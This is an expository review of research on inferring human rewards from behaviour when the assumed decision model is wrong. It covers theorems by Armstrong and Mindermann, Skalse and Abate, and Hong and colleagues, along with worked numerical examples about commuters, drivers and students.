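Knowing the rewards doesn't always allow an observer to identify the bias either. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who each tended to overlook certain objects, and gave the observer the rewards and 125 drives per driver. The observer estimated the tendency to overlook traffic cones quite well, but not the tendency to overlook parked cars. The penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so drivers attended to the cars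 whatever their biases.

### Decision models learned from people

Researchers have trained language models on large collections of human choices, and such models could in principle replace a hand-written decision model. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) finds that the best known of these, Centaur, predicts people's next choices well in several tasks but simulates participants poorly. When the better of two options changed without warning, some simulated participants never adapted. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trains models to predict what share of people will take a gamble and to write out their reasoning.

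Nobody appears to have used such a model to infer rewards. An observer could try by describing the task to the model with different payoffs and checking which description makes the person's choices most probable. This would fail if the model mostly continues the pattern of earlier choices and makes little use of the payoffs. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) checks for this by hiding the instructions or other parts of the experiment and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

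The closest work using human data, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), learns a reward function and part of the decision model together. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The method trains several planners that share one reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead, for example 2, 3, 5 or 10 in the street task. It then learns which mixture of planners best fits each situation.

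On new episodes, the new method predicted 65% of actions in the street task and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Copying people's actions directly, without a reward function, predicted even more (69% and 79%). The recovered rewards changed much less than the predictions did. The new method's rewards had an average correlation with the standard method's of 0.75 in the street task and 0.86 on the highway, while two training runs of the new method correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87. Replacing the decision model therefore altered the rewards only slightly more than repeating the same training did. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the standard method may already have been nearly right, or both methods may share the same error.

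## How wrong a decision model can be before the recovered reward is wrong

Since nobody knows people's true rewards, it would be reassuring to have a proof that a roughly correct decision model always leads to a roughly correct reward function. Most theorems on this question are discouraging. The most general one concerns an observer who assumes nothing about how the demonstrator decides.

### Any behaviour fits any reward function

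*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is a decision model that includes all of the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy. The observer knows the environment and the person's exact policy $\pi$, and looks for pairs with $p(R) = \pi$.

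Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. The proof is trivial, but it means that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Three explanations of the commuter, who rides when the bicycle works and repairs it when it doesn't, are especially simple:

- The commuter is rational. In each state, the action they take has a reward of 1 and any other action has a reward of 0.
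- The commuter is indifferent. All rewards are 0, and the commuter rides out of habit.
- The commuter is anti-rational. The action they take has a reward of −1, any other action has a reward of 0, and they always pick the worst.

An observer can also explain the same behaviour by reversing the sign of the reward function and using a planner that reverses it back. For example, someone who loves cycling and always chooses what they most prefer behaves exactly like someone who hates cycling and always chooses what they least prefer.

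If the observer knows that a demonstrator is optimal, seeing its behaviour in more environments narrows down the possible rewards, much as it did for utilities. More environments don't help here, because all three explanations can be extended to fit whatever the commuter does elsewhere. Acting cautiously doesn't protect an assistant either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors, which shows that for any policy the assistant follows, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

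### A preference for simple explanations

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes very little code, so no pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy. But building each of the three explanations above from the policy also takes very little code, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

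The true pair is probably more complex. It has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to separate mistakes from preferences, and even experts disagree about whether the Allais choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but call it a conjecture.

The problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing two signs takes hardly any code, so the true explanation and its opposite have almost the same complexity in any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a language that gives the true explanation a very short name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

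### What gets around the theorem

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. IRL methods need normative assumptions too. For example, assuming Boltzmann rationality with a positive β excludes the anti-rational commuter, as does Shah and colleagues' assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal.

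Asking the commuter still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. The observer has to assume that the commuter is sincere and knows what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions.

The process that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only four tens can beat, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which fits two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want money and think, from the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confidence, that she will lose.

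If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calculates its chances from the cards and calls when its chances are good, or calculates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. This check works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

### How much error the standard models tolerate

In practice, observers assume a model of how preferences lead to actions, and it is always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete model would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they worked out which errors are harmless.

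Suppose the observer assumes a model $f$, but the demonstrator uses a different model $g$. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and infers a reward function $R_h$ such that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The assumed model is robust to this error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$, if $f$ can explain every policy that the demonstrator might follow, and if the observer would also infer an equivalent reward function when $f$ is correct. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order by average return.

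| Assumed model | When the best policies are certain to be right | When the whole ranking is certain to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | only if the model is exactly correct | never |
| Boltzmann rationality | if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often | if at most β is wrong |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple condition | if at most the weight on randomness is wrong |

Suppose someone takes the better of two options 90% of the time, whatever the stakes. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 correctly infers which option is better, but also infers that the difference in reward is always ln 9 ≈ 2.2. The observer therefore concludes that choosing the wrong mug is as bad as choosing the wrong career. An assistant that relied on these rewards would pick the better mug and the better career, but would make terrible trade-offs when it could secure only one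 of them.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace equivalence with a distance to distinguish small errors from large ones. To compare two reward functions, they remove potential shaping and any shifting of reward between next states that leaves the averages unchanged, then scale both functions to the same length and measure the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function instead of the other does little harm.

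### A discount factor of 0.92 instead of 0.90

A small error can have a large effect by this measure. Suppose a student can take a course that gives a reward of −89 now, because of the effort, and 100 next year, or skip it for 0. With a yearly discount factor of 0.90, the course is worth −89 + 90 = 1 to the student, who takes it 73% of the time if β = 1. An observer knows the immediate reward but not the later one, and assumes a discount factor of 0.92. To explain the 73%, the observer infers a later reward of 90 / 0.92 = 97.8.

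This is only about 2% too low. But at the student's real discount factor, a course with this reward is worth −89 + 0.90 × 97.8 = −0.96. An assistant that used the recovered reward with the correct discount factor would advise against the course.

If the assistant also plans with 0.92, the errors cancel and it gives the right advice, but they stop cancelling when the delay changes. A course that costs 82 and brings the same reward after two years is worth −82 + 81 = −1 to the student. The assistant calculates 0.92² × 97.8 − 82 = 0.8 and recommends the course.

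Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny difference between the discount factors can cause a large error. In any environment where actions make a difference, some true reward functions lead to errors of about 0.5 or more. The proof uses potential shaping. For a student whose discount factor is 0.90, a reward of 0.90x now and a penalty of x next year cancel exactly, but someone who assumes 0.92 sees a loss of 0.02x. If x is large enough, this loss outweighs everything else.

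The smaller the error in the discount factor, the larger these amounts have to be. With an effort of 899 and a later reward of 1,000, assuming a discount factor of 0.902 instead of 0.90 reverses the advice. So the theorem matters most when large costs and benefits nearly cancel over time, as they may when people study, save or exercise. It doesn't apply if, for example, the observer knows that only one transition has a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best.

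### Wrong probabilities and slightly wrong behaviour

Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where someone who tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves, and another −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, with the opposite rewards for moves to the left. Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under both, so they lead to the same behaviour. But an observer who believes that the grid isn't slippery will think that the first describes someone who wants to go right and the second someone who wants to go left.

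The theorem covers errors of any size, but small errors have large effects only when the rewards are extreme. Take the commuter's altered rewards from the background section, 10 for a ride without a breakdown and 15 for a ride with one. If the chance of a breakdown is 21% instead of 20%, the average reward rises only from 11 to 11.05. For the same change to raise the average to 16, the rewards would have to be −89 and 411, and it is hard to imagine a commuter with such preferences.

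Skalse and Abate also prove that under any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, arbitrarily similar policies can come from opposite reward functions. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with β = 1 rides on 50.025% of working mornings if riding is better than the bus by 0.001, and on 49.975% if it is worse by 0.001. An observer would need about 11 million mornings to tell the two apart with 95% confidence.

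Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because the commuter could get a reward of about 10 from every option and still be almost indifferent. The observer would have to assume that the reward differences that affect behaviour are not tiny. This assumption is often reasonable. Even when it is false, someone who is nearly indifferent loses little if an assistant makes the wrong choice in the same environment.

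### Which results cover risk-sensitive demonstrators

Skalse and Abate state their theorems for general decision models, so we can check which of them apply to people who care about risk.

If getting stuck on the pass has a reward of −5, taking the pass has an average reward of 0.4, but a driver who follows prospect theory with the 1992 median parameters still takes the valley road. The driver's most frequent action is therefore not the best one by average reward, so the result on Boltzmann rationality does not guarantee that the observer will recover even the best policy.

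The theorem on discount factors requires that potential shaping doesn't change behaviour. This condition holds for coherent risk measures, including nested ones, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change how they rank options. It also holds for Ratliff and Mazumdar's model, which depends only on surprises. But shaping can change the choices of someone who maximises the expected square root of their total reward, or who compares each reward with a fixed reference point, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting is open.

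The theorem on transition probabilities generally doesn't apply to demonstrators like the commuter, who judged options by their worst fifth of outcomes. It requires that behaviour depend only on average rewards, and the commuter chose differently when the averages stayed the same. That doesn't make such demonstrators safer to learn from, because a wrong probability can look like a different attitude to risk, as with the drivers in the simulator.

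The result on similar policies covers risk-sensitive models with gradual random error, but not a quantile maximiser who switches abruptly from one action to another. All of these theorems also assume that the policy depends only on the current state, which excludes the people who gambled only after earning 1,000 euros.

A further limitation is that Skalse and Abate's distance compares policies by their average return. The distance between the commuter's original and altered rewards is therefore 0, even though the difference between them matters to a cautious commuter.

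### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They describe the reward function by a few parameters θ, such as the value of a goal, and assume that the observer picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the recovered and true θ, and the error in the decision model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the demonstrator's actions are under the true policy than under the assumed one.

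Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model can make the observer's estimate of θ almost as wrong as possible. Their construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. For example, suppose the observer expects all actions between 0 and 1 to be equally likely, but those in an interval of width 0.000001 are really 100 times as likely as the rest. The divergence is below 0.0005, yet an observed action inside the interval could be decisive evidence about θ. Only about one action in 10,000 falls there, so such data would hardly ever occur. Hong and colleagues also consider the case unlikely in practice.

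Their main theorem assumes that policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that as θ moves away from its best-fitting value, the logarithm of the probability of the data falls at least as fast as a quadratic curve with curvature $c$. Then

$$\text{average squared error in } \theta \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}.$$

With unlimited data, the true θ fits the behaviour worse than the best-fitting θ by at most the divergence. If the fit deteriorates quickly with distance from the best-fitting θ, the true θ must be close to it.

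The bound can still be weak. In a choice between two options with β = 1, let θ be the difference in their values. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option, so it falls from 0.25 when θ is 0 to 0.0066 when θ is 5. If the observer has to allow for differences this large, $2/c$ is about 300, and for a divergence of 0.01 the bound allows an error of up to 1.7 in θ.

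Log-concavity can also fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid where going up from the centre is best when the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for two separate ranges of rewards.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for people with wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. For a task with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, their bound is 75,000 times the largest error in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 750, which is too large to be useful in practice.

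In their experiments, small divergences led to small errors in the reward throughout, which is more encouraging than these constants. In three small grids, the demonstrator could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a nearer one worth 1. The researchers made the demonstrator increasingly short-sighted or overconfident about controlling its movements. They then did something similar in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, where the unknown was the landing pad's position.

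They also recorded ten people playing the game. The players often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then tested models of the players that ranged from near-optimal play to this policy. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

This supports the idea that better models lead to better rewards, but each experiment had only one unknown number, which ruled out the large, cancelling rewards that cause problems in Skalse and Abate's theorems. The models of the human players also improved by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. A researcher who corrects one bias and overlooks another is not guaranteed to improve a model in this way.

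The two groups also disagree about what counts as a small error. For the student, recovering a reward of 97.8 instead of 100 is a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but it reverses the ranking of the two options. Skalse and Abate's measure is better for an observer who wants to act on the reward, although its worst cases cover many reward functions that nobody has. If the observer already knows that the reward depends on only a few well-understood features, Hong and colleagues' result is more relevant. Their result also fits the simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which assuming roughly the right bias often avoided much of the harm.

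### Wrong beliefs and missing options

These errors matter in practice to economists who estimate dynamic choice models because, as Rawat and Rust explain, such economists often want to predict how people would respond to a policy that has never existed. For example, Kenneth Gillingham and co-authors estimated the preferences of car owners in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

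Such predictions depend on what people believe as well as what they want. Suppose the commuter rides on 73% of working mornings, and the observer knows β and the rewards for riding and taking the bus. If the commuter believes that a ride leads to a breakdown with probability $q$, the reward for a repair day must be $10 - 2/q$. The table shows this reward for different values of $q$, and the share of rides the observer would predict if a new repair service raised that reward by 5.

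| Believed chance of a breakdown | Inferred reward for a repair day | Predicted share of rides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | 78% |
| 20% | 0 | 81% |
| 40% | 5 | 86% |

All three rows fit the current behaviour perfectly. Economists often choose between them by assuming that people believe the true probabilities. They could instead ask people what they believe or tell them the true probabilities.

An observer can also be wrong about the available options. Suppose the driver can take a train, which is worth 0.2, as well as the pass or the valley road. If getting stuck costs 9, the driver crosses the pass when the risk is at most 8% and takes the train otherwise. An observer who sees only car journeys finds that the driver always chooses the pass. These choices give no lower bound on the cost of getting stuck, so the driver seems much less worried about it than they are. If the observer knew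 the cost and was inferring the driver's attitude to risk, the driver would look less risk-averse for the same reason. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

### Reporting a set of rewards

If one decision model is too risky to rely on, an observer can assume less and report every reward function that remains possible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer states an upper limit ε on how far their average return falls short of the best possible. Each limit is a linear constraint on the rewards, and the feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy all of them.

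If getting stuck has reward −x, the driver who refused a 10% risk of it gave up an average of 0.9 − 0.1x, or nothing if this is negative. To infer a lower bound on x, the observer needs only a limit ε on this loss, whatever the reason for it. With ε = 0, the observer infers that x is at least 9, as it would for a driver who maximises expected value. With ε = 0.4 the bound is 5, and with ε = 0.8 it is 1, the same as for a driver who judges the pass by its worst 20% of outcomes. If ε is 0.9 or more, the observer learns nothing about x from the refusal.

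Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it can approach the set belonging to an optimal demonstrator even if nobody in the group is close to optimal, as long as their strengths cover the task well enough. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal, and measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the recovered reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the group grew from 1 to 20. With a standard maximum-entropy method, which treats frequent behaviour as good behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

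These guarantees hold only if the stated limits are correct. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, while one that is too high excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but that requires an independent way to tell good results from bad. The limits also concern average return, so for a cautious demonstrator they have to be wide enough to include all the average return the person willingly gives up for safety.

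Even with correct limits, the set always includes the reward function that assigns the same reward to everything. To get a single usable answer, Kim and colleagues pick the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over some policy known to be worse, which reintroduces an assumption that can't be checked against the data.

An assistant could instead choose a road only when that road is better for every value of x in the set. Suppose that ε is 0.8 and the driver, who refused a 10% risk, accepts a 1% risk on another day. Then x lies between 1 and 179. The pass is better for every x in this range if the risk is below about 0.56%, and the valley road is better for every x if the risk is above 50%. Between those two risks, the assistant has to ask the driver.
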